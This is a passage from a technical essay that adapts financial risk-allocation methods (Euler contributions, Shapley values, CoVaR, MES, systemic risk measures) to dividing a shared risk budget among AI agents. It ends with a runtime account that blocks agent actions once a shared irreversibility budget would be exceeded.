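Tasche proved the converse, the stronger result. If the risk is a continuously differentiable function of the sizes, no other definition of an agent's contribution gives the right signal for every set of expected profits. He also showed that contributions defined this way add up to the total risk if and only if the risk measure is homogeneous of degree one.

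Suppose each agent's work in the mixed fleet with one shared model is worth 0.05 a day. The fleet then earns 5 a day at a risk of 60.4, a ratio of about 0.08. An agent that shares the model earns 0.05 per unit of risk, while an independent agent earns 5 per unit. Independent agents are clearly the better ones to add in this example, but the choice wouldn't be obvious in a fleet of thousands of agents with overlapping tools and data sources.

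A more intuitive definition of an agent's contribution is the fleet's risk with the agent minus the risk without it. These contributions usually add up to less than the fleet's total risk. In the two-model fleet, retiring one sharing agent lowers the ES by only 0.34, because the days on which the other model fails remain just as bad. The differences sum to about 21 over all hundred agents, so no agent is accountable for the other 10. Scaling them up would match the total, but Tasche notes that the scaled figures are generally no longer a correct guide to which agents to expand.

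Holden warns against measuring total risk with one risk measure and dividing it with another. A firm whose regulator requires VaR might keep VaR for the total and use ES for the shares. In his example with one light-tailed and one heavy-tailed asset, the best portfolio has 30% in the light-tailed asset if the firm uses VaR throughout, and 70% if it uses ES throughout. If the firm mixed the two measures, a manager who equalised the assets' returns on risk would end up far from the best portfolio. An operator who states the shared budget in ES should therefore divide it by ES contributions.

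### What makes a split fair

A department that runs some of the agents will ask whether it is bearing other departments' risks. Denault (2001), in *Coherent allocation of risk capital*, approached this with game theory, treating the parts of a firm as players who share the savings from diversification. Under Denault's axioms, the shares must add up to the total (full allocation), and no group of players may bear more risk than it would have alone (no undercut). Players who add the same risk to any group they join must have equal shares (symmetry), and a guaranteed gain or loss must count at face value (riskless allocation).

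The no-undercut condition matters most in practice, because without it a department could do better by leaving the common budget and holding its own reserve. Expected shortfall (ES) contributions satisfy this condition for the same reason that ES is subadditive.

*Coherent risk measures, coherent capital allocations, and the gradient allocation principle*, by Buch and Dorfleitner, matches these demands to properties of the risk measure. Where the derivatives exist, Euler contributions satisfy full allocation exactly when the measure is positively homogeneous. If it is, they satisfy no undercut exactly when the measure is also subadditive. Riskless allocation corresponds to translation-equivariance. Symmetry holds only if the measure is linear, and under a linear measure diversification does not lower the measured risk.

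Losing symmetry seems acceptable. Suppose agent X loses 1 with probability 1%, and agent Y independently loses 2 with probability 0.5%. Each has a 99% ES of 1 and the pair has an ES of 1.505, so adding either agent to the other raises the ES by 0.505. Symmetry would therefore require equal shares. The Euler contributions are 1 for Y and 0.505 for X, because all of Y's failures are among the pair's worst cases and only about half of X's are. An operator who could reduce one agent's spending cap by a tenth should reduce Y's.

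Kalkbrener (2005), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Capital Allocation*, started from different axioms. The most important is that a part's share never exceeds the risk it would have on its own. He proved that an allocation satisfying his axioms exists if and only if the risk measure is subadditive and positively homogeneous, and that it is then unique. ES meets both conditions and VaR doesn't, so the argument for using ES to set a limit also supports using it to divide that limit.

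### Agents come in whole units

All of this assumes that size can change by small amounts, as it can in a bond portfolio. Some agents can also be made slightly larger or smaller, if size means a spending cap or the number of copies in a large pool. But an operator usually decides only whether to deploy an agent or retire it.

This makes a large difference in the two-model fleet. The two groups have thirty agents each, so their failures cause equal losses, which lie on the border of the worst 1%. If one group gains an agent, its failures push the other group's out of the tail, and the fleet's ES rises by 0.67. If that group instead loses an agent, the ES falls by 0.34. The derivative therefore doesn't exist at this point, and the 0.51 in the table comes from treating the two groups alike. Retiring all thirty agents on one model would lower the fleet's ES only from 31.1 to 30.4, even though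 those agents account for about 15 of the 31.1.

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is designed for players who take part either fully or not at all. A player's Shapley value is the amount the player adds to the total by joining, averaged over every order in which the players could join one at a time.

Suppose three teams run twenty agents each. Teams 1 and 2 share a model, team 3 has its own, and the two models fail independently, each with probability 1%. Each team alone has an ES of 20. Teams 1 and 2 together have an ES of 40, team 3 with either of them has 20.2, and all three have 40.2. Team 3 adds 20 if it joins first and 0.2 if it joins second or third, so its Shapley value is $(20 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 6.8$. Teams 1 and 2 have Shapley values of 16.7 each. The Euler contributions of teams 1, 2 and 3 are 20, 20 and 0.2.

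The Shapley split violates the no-undercut condition, though it may look fairer to teams 1 and 2 because team 3 is also dangerous on its own. Teams 1 and 3 would together bear 23.5, but their joint ES without team 2 is only 20.2, so they would be better off leaving team 2 behind. Under the Euler split they bear exactly 20.2.

Csóka and Pintér (2015) showed in *On the Impossibility of Fair Risk Allocation* that this conflict has no general solution. With coherent risk measures, no allocation method can always satisfy both no undercut and strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity requires that a team which reduces its risk, alone and in every combination with others, never gets a larger share as a result. An operator therefore has to choose between keeping departments inside the common budget and always rewarding those that make their agents safer. In a company whose board can order departments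 to take part, the threat to leave is weak, so I expect the reward to matter more. This reasoning doesn't apply to separate companies that share a budget, because no common board can order them to take part.

The Aumann–Shapley value extends Shapley's idea to players who can take part fractionally. It grows the whole fleet from nothing to full size in equal proportions and adds up each agent's marginal contribution along the way:

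$$K_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial u_i}(\lambda, \dots, \lambda)\, d\lambda .$$

*Sharpening Shapley Allocation* (2025) describes the Aumann–Shapley value as a continuous sum of infinitesimal marginal contributions, with Euler allocation as the special case for homogeneous, differentiable measures. For these measures, the derivatives are the same at every scale, so the integral equals the Euler contribution. Denault's main result was that the Aumann–Shapley value is a coherent and practical way to allocate risk. Boonen, De Waegenaere and Norde (2019) add that this holds only if the value exists, which is in doubt when groups tie, as in the two-model fleet.

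The integral also works without homogeneity. Suppose twenty agents each send one request to the database, which can serve ten at once, so the loss is 10. At full size, each agent's derivative is 1, and the Euler terms sum to 20, twice the actual loss. As the fleet grows from zero, the derivative is 0 until the fleet reaches half its full size and 1 after that, so each agent's Aumann–Shapley value is 0.5 and the values sum to 10. The same approach would suit *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026), which prices individual agent actions with a risk measure that isn't positively homogeneous and treats capital allocation as a complement to that pricing.

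Contributions are harder to compute when each agent must be either in or out of a group than when it can be included fractionally. An exact Shapley value for a hundred different agents requires calculating the risk of about $2^{100}$ groups. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Shapley values to trace extreme events in simulated societies of language-model agents back to particular actions, and handles thousands of actions by random sampling. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Aumann–Shapley value, which allows fractional inclusion, and computes it for 1.67 million accounts on the social network Bluesky in less than ten milliseconds.

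That speed comes from simple formulas for online attention and inequality, and a tail risk would take much longer to simulate. The Bluesky work also shows that a small pilot can mismeasure contributions. In a sample of 100 drawn from the most visible accounts, the top tenth of accounts by followers received 48% of the attribution for one topic, compared with 24% in the full population. No single scaling factor can correct such errors in general unless the quantity is linear across agents, and ES isn't. Ten independent agents from the hundred-agent example have a 99% ES of about 1.4, or 0.14 each, while each agent in the full hundred contributes only 0.044.

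### Shares that move when other agents change

When the operator moved thirty agents to a second model, the contributions of the other seventy changed, even though those agents had not. The contributions of the thirty that stayed on the original model fell from 1 to about 0.51, and those of the forty independent agents doubled from 0.01 to 0.02.

This is correct as a measurement, since the independent agents now account for a larger part of a smaller tail. But it makes a contribution awkward to use as a limit. A team can leave its agents unchanged and still exceed its share because of something another department did. The team also can't check its own compliance, because the calculation requires data on the whole fleet. Tasche mentions critics who think Euler allocation doesn't suit large institutions with decentralised risk management, and others who argue that insurers don't need to allocate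 capital at all.

Holden's remedy is to judge an investment that a firm can't easily withdraw from by its average contribution over the whole commitment, simulating how the rest of the portfolio might change. An operator could similarly fix an agent's share for a quarter, based on the fleet it expects to run, and hold back part of $B$ for surprises. This would give teams stable limits, but the shares would always be somewhat out of date. Fleets can change much faster than loan books, so a quarter may be too long.

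Much of the work on dividing risk among AI components avoids the problem by not using tail contributions. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) divides an allowed probability of failure among agents that work in sequence. It uses the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances. *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (2025) divides a shared risk allowance among moving agents, either equally or with more for those on riskier routes, then transfers some of the unused allowance to agents that can't otherwise find a path. *CENTRY* (2026) adds separate budgets for data, hardware and models to get the system's budget. These methods are simpler to run, but they don't loosen the limits when failures happen at different times, which is also the main drawback of per-agent limits.

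### A split is only as good as the joint distribution

Targino and colleagues assume that the bank already knows the distribution of each loss and the copula that describes how the losses depend on one another. This is a reasonable way to isolate the allocation problem, but for a fleet of agents, estimating the distributions and the dependence is harder than allocating the budget.

Suppose an operator of the mixed fleet believes that the shared model fails with probability 0.2%, when the true figure is 1%, and that the sixty agents that share it otherwise fail independently, often enough that each fails 1% of the time overall. Each agent's own record fits this belief as well as it fits the truth. The operator would calculate a fleet ES of about 15.5, with about 0.23 from each sharing agent and 0.04 from each independent one. The true values are 60.4, 1 and 0.01. The operator would therefore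 think the fleet was within a budget of 20 when its ES was three times that. The operator would also think that replacing a sharing agent with an independent one would cut that agent's contribution by a factor of about six, when it would actually cut it by a factor of a hundred.

The shares would still add up exactly if the estimated joint distribution were wrong, because Euler's theorem holds for any joint distribution. This can make a budget look more rigorous than it is. An operator who moves from per-agent limits to tail contributions gets credit for diversification but has to rely on an estimate of the joint tail.

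### A proposal for AI components

Quantified Uncertainty's *Delegation Risk*, a framework for handing tasks to people or software while limiting the possible damage, makes the most explicit proposal to use this method for AI. Its chapter *Euler Allocation* divides an annual risk budget of $10 million within an AI research organisation. The research and engineering divisions receive $4 million each and operations receives $2 million. Engineering gives $2 million of its share to code generation, which divides it among a coordinator ($500,000), a code generator ($800,000), a verifier ($400,000) and a human approval step ($300,000).

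Dividing a budget in stages is sound if the amounts are Euler contributions. Targino and colleagues show that dividing a bank's ES among business units, and then each unit's share among its types of risk, gives the same result as dividing the total directly. But the amounts in the $10 million example are only illustrative and were not calculated from a joint distribution.

By the proposal's own account, AI lacks a suitable risk measure, and the main challenge is defining appropriate homogeneous measures. It suggests the probability of harm to the whole system as one candidate. It also notes that Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, tiers that the AI developer uses to match safeguards to a model's capabilities, lack the continuous differentiability that Euler allocation requires. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Quantified Risk Budgeting* also says that such measures still have to be developed, and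 it calls verification the weakest link in AI safety.

Probability of harm is unsuitable because doubling every loss leaves the probability that some loss occurs unchanged, so the Euler terms would sum to zero. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Formalization* uses expected cost instead, which adds up the probability of each harm times its damage. Expected cost is homogeneous and easy to split, but it ignores whether harms coincide. In the mixed fleet, every agent would receive 0.01, whether or not it shares a model with fifty-nine others.

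ES in dollars already has the property the proposal requires, and it is differentiable except where groups tie. The larger difficulty is the assumption that $L(u) = \sum_i u_i L_i$, which means that doubling an agent's size doubles its loss in every case. This is plausible for an agent that issues refunds up to a cap, but much less plausible for a coding agent, which can delete an entire production database whether it runs ten tasks a day or twenty.

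## The view that the system should be measured as a whole

Per-agent limits and Euler contributions both start from each agent's own losses and assume that the fleet's loss is their sum. Economists who studied the 2008 financial crisis started from the system instead. A bank's risk in isolation had poorly predicted how much it would endanger other banks, so they looked for measures that connect one bank's losses with the whole sector's. Other researchers dropped the assumption that losses add, which matters for cases like the overloaded database.

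### The fleet's risk when one agent has failed

Adrian and Brunnermeier (2008), in *CoVaR*, proposed the VaR of the financial system given that one institution is in a particular state. The prefix stands for "conditional". If $X_i$ is the institution's loss, $X_{\text{sys}}$ the system's loss and $C$ an event that concerns institution $i$, the CoVaR at level $q$ is the number for which

$$P\big(X_{\text{sys}} \le \mathrm{CoVaR}_q^{C} \,\big|\, C\big) = q .$$

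The institution's contribution is the difference between the CoVaR when it is in distress and the CoVaR when it is in its ordinary state:

$$\Delta\mathrm{CoVaR}_q = \mathrm{CoVaR}_q^{\,X_i=\mathrm{VaR}_q(X_i)} - \mathrm{CoVaR}_q^{\,X_i=\mathrm{median}} .$$

Distress here means a loss equal to the institution's own VaR. A fixed loss, such as 10%, would be a much more extreme event for a cautious bank than for a reckless one, so using it could make the cautious bank look more dangerous.

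This choice doesn't work for agents that rarely fail. In the mixed fleet of sixty agents on one model and forty independent ones, each agent's 95% VaR and median loss are both 0, so every agent's ΔCoVaR would be 0. But the general definition allows any event $C$, and the natural one is the agent's failure.

If a sharing agent has failed, the shared model has failed, and the sixty agents that use it lose 60 in total. The forty independent agents lose at most 1 with probability 93.9% and at most 2 with probability 99.3%, so the fleet's 95% CoVaR is 62. If an independent agent has failed, the shared model is probably still sound, and the CoVaR is 3. If the agent has not failed, the CoVaR is 2 for either kind. The ΔCoVaR is therefore 60 for a sharing agent and 1 for an independent one.

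Subtracting the ordinary state matters more at stricter levels. At 99.5%, the CoVaR is 63 after a sharing agent's failure and 61 after an independent agent's, which makes the two look almost equally dangerous. The second figure is high only because a failure of the shared model is likely enough to affect the CoVaR at this stricter level, whatever the independent agent does. The figure would be 60 without the independent agent's failure, so that agent's ΔCoVaR is still 1.

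ΔCoVaR separates the two kinds of agent well, but it can't be used to divide a budget, because the hundred values sum to 3,640 in a fleet that can't lose more than 100. An agent also doesn't lower its ΔCoVaR by failing less often. If one of the sixty agents that share a model gets a filter that blocks nine in ten of the model's faults, its Euler contribution at the 99% level falls from 1 to 0.1. Its ΔCoVaR stays at 60, because whenever it does fail, the other fifty-nine have failed too.

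Adrian and Brunnermeier also warn that the measure is not causal. It captures both spillovers from one institution to others and exposure to a common cause. The mixed fleet has no spillovers, and retiring one sharing agent would reduce the damage by 1, not by 60.

Unlike a bank supervisor, an operator of agents can separate the two effects by making one agent fail on purpose in a test environment. If a corrupted sharing agent leaves the other fifty-nine unharmed, the ΔCoVaR of 60 comes from the common cause, and isolating agents from one another won't reduce it. If the other agents fail too, isolation may help.

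### The agent's loss when the fleet does badly

The opposite direction is to start from the system's bad days and average one institution's losses over them. Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring Systemic Risk*, call this the marginal expected shortfall (MES). They write the return of a bank as $R = \sum_i y_i r_i$, where $y_i$ is the weight of business unit $i$ and $r_i$ its return, and differentiate the bank's ES:

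$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{ES}}{\partial y_i} = -E\big[r_i \mid R \le -\mathrm{VaR}\big] = \mathrm{MES}_i .$$

They then treat the financial system as one large bank whose units are the individual banks. If we replace negative returns with losses and banks with agents, the right-hand side becomes $E[L_i \mid L \ge \mathrm{VaR}(L)]$, which is agent $i$'s contribution to the fleet's ES. MES is thus the Euler contribution per unit of size. In the mixed fleet, the MES at the 99% level is 1 for a sharing agent and 0.01 for an independent one.

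The equality holds only if the system's loss is the sum of the losses being compared. Bank researchers often use a broader measure of loss. *Estimation of the marginal expected shortfall* (Cai, Einmahl and colleagues, 2013), for example, conditions on extreme losses of the entire stock market. The individual figures still rank the banks, but they no longer add up to the risk of the banking sector.

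Acharya and colleagues prefer MES to CoVaR for ranking because its condition, a bad day for the system, is the same for every bank. They add that under some distributions CoVaR ranks two banks equally if they have the same correlation with the market, even if one is far more volatile. The normal distribution shows why. When bank $i$ moves from its median loss to its VaR, its loss rises by $\sigma_i\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$, where $\sigma_i$ is its volatility and $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the normal quantile, about 1.64 at the 95% level. The system's expected loss rises by $\rho_i\,\sigma_{\text{sys}}/\sigma_i$ for each unit of that increase, where $\rho_i$ is the correlation. Multiplying the two gives

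$$\Delta\mathrm{CoVaR}_q = \rho_i\,\sigma_{\text{sys}}\,\Phi^{-1}(q),$$

from which the bank's own volatility has dropped out. Its MES, by contrast, grows with its volatility.

MES is also easy to compute. It is a bank's average return on the market's worst 5% of days. Together with leverage, it had significant power to explain which firms did badly in the 2007–2009 crisis, judged by their capital shortfalls in the official 2009 stress tests, the falls in their share prices and the rising cost of insuring their debt. Each firm's own volatility and tail losses explained little. This is good evidence for measuring the system as a whole, though it comes from a single crisis.

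A 5% cutoff would distinguish sharing agents from independent ones in the mixed fleet less clearly, because four-fifths of the worst 5% of days would be days on which a few independent agents happen to fail together. A sharing agent's MES would fall to 0.2 and an independent agent's would rise to about 0.05, so the ratio between them would drop from 100 to about 4.

Losses alone do not show whether a bank will fail, since that also depends on the capital it has to absorb them. In Acharya and colleagues' model, a crisis occurs when the total capital of all banks, $W$, falls below a fraction $z$ of their total assets, $A$, and the cost to the economy grows in proportion to the gap. A bank's systemic expected shortfall (SES) is the amount by which it is expected to be undercapitalised in such a crisis. With $a_i$ for its assets and $w_i$ for its capital,

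$$\mathrm{SES}_i = E\big[z a_i - w_i \,\big|\, W < zA\big].$$

The banks' values sum to the expected gap for the whole sector. In the model, the best policy taxes each bank on its share of this gap and on the losses that its failure would impose on those who guarantee its debts, so that the bank pays in advance for the damage it may do.

SRISK, which Brownlees and Engle developed, is a variant of SES that one can compute from published accounts and share prices. It is the capital a bank would be expected to lack after a severe fall in the market. If $D_i$ is the bank's debt, $E_i$ the market value of its equity, $k$ the required ratio of equity to assets, and $\mathrm{LRMES}_i$ the share of its equity value that it would lose in the market fall, then

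$$\mathrm{SRISK}_i = k D_i - (1-k)\,E_i\,(1-\mathrm{LRMES}_i).$$

For example, a bank might have debt of 90 and equity of 10, and stand to lose half its equity in the crisis. The loss would leave it with equity of 5 and assets of 95. At a required ratio of 8%, it would need equity of 7.6, so its SRISK is the shortfall of 2.6.

| Measure | Condition | What it measures under that condition |
|---|---|---|
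| ΔCoVaR | One institution is in distress | Rise in the system's VaR |
| MES | The system has one of its worst days | The institution's average loss |
| SES | The system lacks capital | The institution's average lack of capital |
| SRISK | The market has fallen severely | The same, from debt and share prices |

### From many losses to one

An aggregation function $\Lambda$ describes how losses combine, which none of these four measures does. It turns the separate outcomes $x_1,\dots,x_n$ into one loss for society. Applying a risk measure $\rho$, such as ES, to that loss gives the risk of the system, $\rho(\Lambda(X))$. In 2013, Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi proposed axioms that a measure of the whole system should satisfy, and showed that any measure satisfying them splits into these two steps.

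If $\Lambda$ is the sum and $\rho$ is ES, this is the ES of a shared budget. $\Lambda$ can also contain a threshold. For the database that serves ten requests at once, $x_i$ is 1 if agent $i$ sends a request and 0 otherwise, and $\Lambda(x) = \max(\sum_i x_i - 10,\, 0)$. The measured risk then includes the overload that per-agent limits miss.

Modeling spillovers requires a more elaborate function. The standard one comes from Eisenberg and Noe's model of banks that owe one another money. Each bank pays its debts in full if it can, and otherwise shares out everything it has, including what other banks pay it. Since every payment depends on the others, one has to solve for all of them together. *Can Nash inform capital requirements?* (Ararat and Feinstein, 2025) gives an example in which bank 1 owes 1 to society and 1 to bank 2, while bank 2 owes 1 to society and 0.5 to bank 1. If bank 1 has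 1.5 in cash and bank 2 has 0.5, both can pay everyone. If bank 1 loses all its cash, society receives 0.1 from bank 1 and only 0.4 from bank 2, even though bank 2's own cash has not changed.

The choice of $\Lambda$ also determines whether spreading risk is safe. *Measures of Systemic Risk* (Feinstein, Rudloff and Weber, 2015) shows that mixing two acceptable systems gives an acceptable system if the acceptance criterion is convex and $\Lambda$, written as a loss, is convex too. The sum and the database function meet this condition, but the loss function for a file and its backup does not. If one agent deletes every file but no backups, or another deletes every backup but no files, no data are lost. If instead the first deletes a random half of the files and the second an independently chosen half of the backups, about a quarter of the data are permanently lost. A fleet with many such pairs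 is therefore safer when the damage is concentrated on one side, contrary to the usual advice to diversify.

### Limits set before the harms combine

The amount $\rho(\Lambda(X))$ is the money needed to put things right after the losses have worked their way through the system. Feinstein and colleagues call it the cost of a bail-out, and object that regulators want capital in place beforehand, when it can still stop the losses from spreading. Let $X$ now stand for the banks' wealth, so that larger values of $X$ and $\Lambda$ are better. The two approaches then compute

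$$\min\{k : \Lambda(X) + k \text{ is acceptable}\} \quad\text{and}\quad \min\Big\{\sum_i k_i : \Lambda(X + k) \text{ is acceptable}\Big\},$$

where "acceptable" means that the risk measure is at most 0. In the second formula $k$ is a list with one amount per bank, which each bank holds before the losses combine.

The two answers can differ a lot. When Ararat and Feinstein gave the two banks random assets and required them to repay, on average, 95% of what they owed society, the bail-out cost was 0.44 and the advance capital was 1.07. A bail-out payment counts towards the average even when society has already been paid, whereas spare capital in a healthy bank stays there. When the requirement applied to the average of the worst 5% of cases, the amounts were much closer, at 1.69 and 1.73. A common fund that goes to whichever bank needs it, proposed by Biagini and co-authors, required only 1.64.

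Many lists of capital amounts may be acceptable, and Feinstein and colleagues take the whole set of them as the measure of risk:

$$R(X) = \{m : \Lambda(X+m) \text{ is acceptable}\}.$$

A set is harder to use than a number, but a single number for each bank can leave out the connections between banks. Ararat and Feinstein cite their earlier proof that if a convex risk measure gives each bank a single number, then (under a mild continuity condition) that number can depend only on the bank's own situation.

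A fleet of two teams that use the database illustrates such a set. Each team has its own signal, which prompts all its agents to send a request at once. Each signal arrives in 5% of minutes, independently of the other. The operator accepts a 99% ES of at most 1. Both signals arrive together in 0.25% of minutes, so if neither team has more than ten agents, the ES is a quarter of the number by which their combined size exceeds ten. The operator can therefore accept teams of ten and four, seven and seven, or any other sizes that add up to fourteen, as long as neither team exceeds ten. The only acceptable fleet with a larger team has eleven agents in one team and none in the other.

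The correct limit for team 1 depends on the size of team 2. An operator who wants fixed limits that each team can check alone has to choose one pair, such as seven and seven. Team 1 then can't grow to ten even when team 2 has shrunk to four. Feinstein and colleagues accept this restriction for banks because fixed requirements are easier to communicate and one bank's choice no longer changes what another may do.

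### Choosing one allocation from the set

Feinstein and colleagues reduce the set to one allocation by setting a price $w_i$ on each bank's capital and choosing the acceptable list with the lowest total price, $\sum_i w_i m_i$. For the two teams, the equivalent is to choose the acceptable pair whose agents do the most valuable work. If an agent in team 1 is worth more than one in team 2, the best pair is ten agents in team 1 and four in team 2, or eleven and none if the team 1 agent is worth more than four times as much. If agents in both teams are worth the same, all pairs that add up to fourteen tie for best, so the rule doesn't give a single answer.

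The cheapest list of capital requirements can also be unfair. Ararat and Feinstein calculated it for 87 European banks, using data from the official 2011 stress test. They assumed equal prices and a 10% loss on every bank's exposures, and required that society receive 97.5% of what it was due. A few banks had large negative requirements, so they could take money out while others put more in.

Their alternative is a game. They first split the aggregation function into parts $\Lambda_i$, one for each bank, whose sum is never more than $\Lambda$. In the payment network, bank $i$'s part is what it pays society minus the required fraction of what it owes society. Each bank then takes the others' capital as given and holds the least with which its own part is acceptable:

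$$r_i = \inf\{m_i : \Lambda_i(X, (m_i, r_{-i})) \text{ is acceptable}\},$$

where $r_{-i}$ stands for the other banks' capital. An allocation in which every bank does this at once is a Nash equilibrium, because no bank can lower its capital alone without breaking its own requirement.

If the risk measure is coherent, a system whose parts are each acceptable is also acceptable as a whole. This can fail when the measure is convex but not positively homogeneous. Ararat and Feinstein give an example in which two perfectly linked banks each pass on their own but fail as a pair. Nagaraj and Lee also drop positive homogeneity, so their measure would not guarantee that a fleet of individually acceptable agents is acceptable as a whole.

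An equilibrium exists if capital placed in a bank helps that bank's part of $\Lambda$ more than the same capital placed in another bank. More exactly, there must be a constant $c < 1$ such that $c$ units in bank $i$ do at least as much for $\Lambda_i$ as one unit in any other bank. The banks' best responses then form a continuous map from a bounded box of allocations into itself, which has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. The equilibrium is unique if $c < 1/(n-1)$ for $n$ banks, a very strict condition that requires $c$ below about 1% with a hundred banks. Uniqueness can fail with as few as three banks, depending on how one splits $\Lambda$.

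In the payment network, an equilibrium exists as long as every bank owes something to society, and Ararat and Feinstein found no case with more than one. For the 87 European banks, the Nash allocation required €728,321 million in total. This was less than €5 million more than the cheapest list, and it spread the burden much more evenly. But the test used one fixed loss, so it does not show how the rule behaves when the banks' losses are uncertain and linked.

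The Nash rule doesn't help the two teams. Requests from either team add the same load to the database, so the constant $c$ is 1 and the theorem doesn't apply. Every pair of team sizes that adds up to fourteen, with neither team above ten, is an equilibrium. So is eleven and zero, where the team that grew first has shut out the other. The rule suits fleets in which each team's controls mostly protect its own work, but when all the harm comes from one shared bottleneck, someone has to ration its use.

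Departments might also want to choose whom they share a budget with. *Systemic risk models for disjoint and overlapping groups with equilibrium strategies* (Feng, Fouque and colleagues, 2022) studies banks that choose their own risk-sharing groups. One large group always has the lowest total risk in this model, but the banks don't always form it. Suppose four banks form two pairs, with a correlation of about −0.23 or lower within each pair and none between the pairs. The banks in each pair then hedge each other well enough that keeping the two pairs separate is an equilibrium. Safe combinations of agents could leave a common budget for the same reason, unless the operator requires them to stay.

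### What agents have in place of capital

Much of this machinery relies on market prices and balance sheets, which banks have and agents lack. Adrian and Brunnermeier estimated CoVaR from the weekly share prices of listed American financial firms from 1971 to 2013. Agents have no share price, so an operator would have to use records of failures, which are far scarcer. SES and SRISK also need a balance sheet, but a team's budget can stand in for capital. If team $i$ has a budget $b_i$ and the budgets sum to $B$, the counterpart of SES is $E[L_i - b_i \mid L > B]$, the team's average overrun when the fleet exceeds its total budget. Suppose the mixed fleet has a budget of 40, split by headcount. When the shared model fails, the sixty agents that share it exceed their budget of 24 by 36, and the other forty stay 15.6 below their budget of 16, so the fleet is 20.4 over budget.

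Such a budget records how much harm is allowed, but it doesn't absorb any. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a fleet has nothing equivalent to capital. Capital works for a bank because money and losses have the same unit, because a dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss wherever it arises, and because a later payment can make good a loss of money. Harm by agents comes in several units. The controls that limit it, which they call containment, are human review, ways to undo an action, narrow permissions and off switches. These controls aren't interchangeable as dollars are, since spare reviewers don't help restore a deleted file, and no reserve can undo a leak of personal data.

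The effect of a control also varies. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, the first units of review capacity each cut the 99% VaR of financial harm by about $4,000, and the last by about $600, because there was less left to catch.

They therefore measure risk by the set of control settings under which the remaining harm is acceptable. They set a separate expected shortfall (ES) limit for each kind of harm. The treasury owns the limit for money, the head of security owns the one for data, and the compliance department owns the one for breaches of rules. The set of acceptable control settings is close to Feinstein and colleagues' set, with controls in place of capital. Feinstein and colleagues' framework already allows capital to have a random and nonlinear effect, so the main addition is the vector of limits.

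In the simulation, a fleet with too little review was unacceptable however easy its other actions were to undo, because some payments could not be reversed. Even with generous review, each session had a 0.066% chance of letting such a payment through. At a typical $80,000 each, those payments alone put the 99% expected shortfall at about $5,300, above the $2,500 limit. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the only effective protection against irreversible harm is to make the agent unable to take the action.

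This conclusion follows partly from the assumptions. The formal proof assumes that review has no effect on irreversible actions, although review stops most of them in the simulation. A company that requires two people to approve every large transfer, for example, is reviewing actions before they cause harm. The claim that agents have no equivalent of capital is also too strong for purely financial harms, since an operator can hold cash against mistaken refunds as a bank holds capital against bad loans. The argument is much stronger for leaked data and physical injury, where victims can be compensated but the harm cannot be undone. For those harms, the bail-out form of a systemic risk measure has little use, but the form that sets controls before the harms combine still applies.

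The aggregation function $\Lambda$ is the hardest part to transfer from finance to AI agents. Contracts fix what banks owe one another, but the data on the 87 European banks gave only each bank's total debts to other banks, so Ararat and Feinstein had to reconstruct the individual debts statistically. For AI agents, no contract lists how one agent's output becomes another's input, or which agents can reach both a file and its backup. An operator can write down the bottlenecks it knows about, such as databases and human reviewers, and test them, but a bottleneck missing from $\Lambda$ adds nothing to the measured risk, however many agents depend on it.

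## The view that every action should be charged to one running account

To measure the whole system, someone must specify in advance how harms combine. A running account defers this until an agent is about to act, then blocks the action if its charge would take the total over the shared budget. Mohammadi calls such an account an irreversibility budget. Sahoo (2026) had already used that name in *The Controllability Trap* for a cap at which military agents pause until a human authorises them again.

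### How the account works

The account belongs to the runtime, the software that carries out the agents' tool calls, so an agent can't set its own price or skip the charge. For each action with an outside effect, the runtime estimates the loss that would remain after any refund, reversal or repair. The charge for action $e$ is a high quantile of that loss, for example

$$c(e) = \mathrm{VaR}_{95\%}(\text{loss from } e \text{ that survives recovery}).$$

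The charge for a cancelled draft order would be almost nothing, while the charge for a signed long-term contract might be nearly the contract's full value. Each charge counts against three budgets: the agent's, its workflow's, and the tenant's. The tenant is the company or department that owns the agents. The budgets renew after a fixed period, such as a trading day.

Before an action, the runtime adds its charge to the amounts already reserved and committed at each of the three levels. If any level would go over its budget, the runtime blocks the action. Otherwise, it reserves the charge, then marks it as committed once the action has gone through. If the agent drops the action, or a later refund succeeds, the runtime cancels the reservation and the amount becomes available again.

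The check and the update have to happen as one operation. Otherwise two agents can both see that $10,000 is left and both spend it. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning budgets for model usage, and reproduced this fault. Sub-agents that shared a counter without coordination overspent in all 30 runs, but they never overspent with any of three coordinated versions, one of which was an ordinary counter with a lock. Mohammadi's account takes about 2.6 microseconds to reserve and confirm a charge in the memory of one machine, but a company with agents on many machines would also need those machines to agree on the balance.

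Setting the charge for each action just before it runs lets the account catch some harms that are not simply the sum of each action's separate harm. If one agent deletes a file while a backup exists, it does little harm, but if a second agent then deletes the backup, the data is lost. A runtime that looks up the current state can charge the second agent for the full value of the data, unless both charges were set before either agent acted. Chen's protocol guards against such outdated charges by checking, just before execution, whether the records behind the charge have changed. If they have, the agent needs a new charge or has to fall back on a safe default.

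Stockbrokers in the United States already work under a rule of this kind. The SEC, the US securities regulator, requires them to block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset aggregate credit or capital threshold, as well as orders that are individually too large. But *Market Access Rule*, published by the brokers' own regulatory body, FINRA, reports that some firms have set unreasonable capital thresholds and aggregate daily limits. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes a similar rolling ceiling for banks' customer-service agents, and recommends that the bank also monitor it across all agents that share a vendor's model.

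### The purchasing simulation

Mohammadi tested the account on a simulated fleet of fifty purchasing agents. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company tolerates $250,000 of unrecovered loss over 1,000 time steps. In an ordinary step each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order. A price alert that reaches all of them raises that chance to 5% for fifty steps. The median order is about $15,000, and the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average. The 95th percentile of the unrecovered share of an order is 52%, so the account charges 52 cents for every dollar ordered.

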